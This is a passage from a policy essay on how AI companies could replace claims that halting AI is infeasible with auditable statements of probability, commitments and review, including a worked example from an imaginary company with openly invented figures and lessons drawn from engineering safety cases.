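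The public may not believe even a clear promise. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that a company is hard to trust when it says it will stop once the situation becomes dangerous, and more convincing when it makes a real sacrifice now. He compares planning to stop later to braking only at the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may prove weaker than the driver thought.

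In its statement, a company could commit to an action that others can measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by a year. If a company promised to cut its share to 15 percent within 30 days, an auditor could confirm whether it had done so. The company could practise by making a smaller cut today.

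### "Stopping AI is infeasible", rewritten

The following statement is by an imaginary American company near the front of the field. Figures and dates in italics are invented.

1. **Version.** We are talking about an agreement between the United States and China to halt all training runs larger than today's largest for at least two years. One company can stop for a while, and we make no claim about a permanent halt. Nothing physical prevents a two-year halt, but we doubt that the governments would agree to one and keep to it. Separately, we would not want one at present, because it would delay medical benefits.
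2. **Probability and time span.** We think there is a *12 percent* chance that such a halt begins by the end of *2030* and lasts two years. If the US government seriously tried to negotiate one in that time, we would say *30 percent*.
3. **Grounds.** We put the chance that the US government tries at *40 percent*, because the president opposes global rules but leaves office in January 2029. If it tries, we think China is *40 percent* likely to agree: it has called for human control of AI, but it would be giving up a chance to catch up. If both agree, we think the halt is *75 percent* likely to last, because large data centres are hard to hide but the tools for checking what their chips are doing are unfinished.
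4. **Our own effect.** If we promised to join, we think the chance that the government tries would rise from *40* to *45 percent*, and the overall chance of a halt from *12* to *13.5 percent*. If we stopped alone, we would delay frontier AI by about *one month*.
5. **Financial interest.** A two-year halt would cost us about *$40 billion* in revenue. A halt that covered only our rivals would make us richer.
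6. **What would change our minds.** Our *30 percent* would rise to about *53 percent* if China publicly accepted inspectors in its largest data centres, and to *38 percent* if monitoring devices caught *nearly all* the hidden training runs in an independent trial. It would fall to about *8 percent* if China rejected a serious offer.
7. **What we would do.** If the figure passes *50 percent*, we will tell legislators within *30 days* that we now think a halt is feasible, and publicly support negotiations. If the two governments sign an agreement, we will stop every training run it covers on the date it sets.
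8. **Review.** We will review this statement on *30 June 2027*, or within *two weeks* of any event listed in item 6.

The overall figure of 12 percent is the product of the three chances in item 3 (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75). Leaving out the first, the chance that the US government tries, gives a 30 percent chance of success if it does try (0.4 × 0.75). A legislator deciding whether to support an attempt needs the 30 percent figure, because the 12 percent includes a guess about what she and her colleagues will do. A critic who thinks China is 60 percent likely to agree can replace the remaining 0.4 with 0.6, which raises the 30 percent to 45 percent.

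The company could not keep the word "infeasible" in the rewritten statement. At a 30 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth making if success would be worth more than about three and a third times what the attempt gives up. The company could still oppose a halt, but it would have to argue that a halt would do harm or that negotiating for one would give up too much. People who privately want a halt but call it infeasible for tactical reasons, as Leahy and Gabe describe, would also have to choose between the two claims.

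The numbers are guesses, but a company that says "infeasible" is guessing too, and readers can't tell whether it means 1 percent or 30. The company can show its uncertainty by giving ranges. If each of the three chances could be ten percentage points higher or lower, the overall figure lies between about 6 and 21 percent.

A company could fill in most of this today. It decides the version, the dates and the promises itself, and it can base its probability judgements on public evidence. For item 1, it can cite this year's pauses, such as the one at OpenAI reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). For item 4, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's share filing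 already describes how industry-wide pacing could hurt the company's growth.

The rest of items 4 and 5 requires private information, such as revenue forecasts and how rivals reacted to past launches. Outsiders can still make a start, as Lifland did with his estimate for Anthropic's training delay. A company with better data could at least make a similar estimate.

### What carries over from safety cases

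Engineers have long written arguments that other people must be able to challenge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

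Safety engineers, like Toulmin, want a warrant that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but gives no argument connecting the two. A public statement that AI cannot be stopped would have the same gap if it only listed China's data centres.

An inevitability statement should also come before the decision it is meant to justify. A company that has already ordered the chips when it first asks whether anyone could stop AI has a strong reason to conclude that nobody could. Engineers treat safety cases similarly, beginning them when they start designing a system and keeping them up to date until it goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to write their safety cases after building a model, and then argue that it is safe because tests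 found nothing wrong.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company admits that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. Another team member writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the case and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

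The dissent report would be the easiest part to copy. A company could pay a critic such as Lifland to write one and publish it, with a reply, next to its own statement. The plan for an invalid case corresponds to item 7 of the checklist. It matters more here than in engineering, where a regulator can ground an aircraft if its safety case fails. If an argument for inevitability fails, nothing happens unless the company has said what it will do.

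The comparison is weaker on evidence, because engineers can repeatedly test a jet engine by firing birds into it, but nobody can rerun a treaty with China to see how often it fails. Westover thinks even safety cases are premature for AI, because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects the cases to rest on unprincipled judgements, and companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Forecasts about diplomacy depend even more on judgement. A reviewer of an inevitability statement should therefore check the facts and arithmetic, but not certify that AI is unstoppable.

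### One document or many, and who sees the secrets

A long document can cover objections properly, but few people will read it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) examines when and how developers might hold AI back. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The audio version lasts 82 minutes, and a senator preparing for a hearing will probably see one quoted sentence from an essay that long. Companies should therefore publish a short claim that states what kind of halt they mean, how likely it is and by what date, with a link to the full argument. For example, a company could say on television, "We think a two-year halt by the United States and China is unlikely before 2031."

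If some of its evidence is secret, the company can publish two estimates, one based on all its evidence and one based only on what is public. If the figures are 12 and 20 percent, readers know they are taking the eight-point difference on trust, and a reviewer can check whether the secret evidence justifies it. Who is best placed to review the evidence depends on what is secret.

Auditors are well suited to reviewing technical and commercial secrets, such as how a company uses its chips. Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. But auditors also depend on what employees will tell them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety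 staff. They say that the way the company handled their firing has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts as they used to. A credible review must therefore protect employees who talk to auditors. Auditors also have no special knowledge of which agreements China would sign.

Legislators can judge that better, and members of the congressional intelligence committees already hear classified evidence in private and can act on what they learn. The danger is political pressure. The AI Futures Project warns that a malicious or incompetent government can more easily abuse rules based on subjective risk assessments. Other officials can enforce promises. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, state attorneys general secured commitments from the company on safety and security decisions. The campaign relies on public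 information to assess whether OpenAI has kept those commitments, so officials who review secret evidence should publish at least their conclusions.

A citizens' panel would be well suited to judging whether ordinary people can follow the public argument and whether a 30 percent chance is worth pursuing, though not to checking secret intelligence. Ireland asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. A panel on AI could hear from the company, its critics and the auditors, and then publish its reasons.

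### Boilerplate and silence

Companies might learn to fill in all eight items without telling the public anything useful. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a similar problem, in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some thirty years. A company that already believes AI will be built anyway could make the same mistake.

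American securities rules show how hard it is to prevent this. In 2020 regulators told companies to put generic risks at the end of the risk section and to summarise the section if it ran past 15 pages, yet Anthropic's risk section is still as long as a book. Adding more items to the checklist would probably make the problem worse. A better check is to replace the company's name with a rival's. If the statement still reads as true, the company hasn't really answered items 4 and 5.

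Numbers also make boilerplate riskier for the company, because events can prove the numbers wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the event never happens, a company that gave it a 90 percent chance scores 0.81, and one that gave it 50 percent scores 0.25. One forecast is too few to judge a company by, and the main forecast in the example could take until 2032 to settle. The statement should therefore include shorter-term forecasts, such as whether the United States and China will publish a shared test for dangerous models by the end of 2027.

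The opposite worry is that companies would say nothing. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a careful lawyer might advise it to publish no probabilities. Silence is an improvement if a company has no grounds for saying that AI is unstoppable, but if it has good grounds, the public loses evidence that perhaps nobody else has, and the subject is left to less careful speakers. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by protecting honest forecasts that have a reasonable basis, even if they turn out to be wrong.

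Most companies that say AI cannot be stopped want something from the people they tell, such as a weaker bill or more time. Those people can make vagueness less useful to the companies. A senator, for example, can ask a witness about each of the eight items without a new law, and can give the claim no weight if the witness won't answer.
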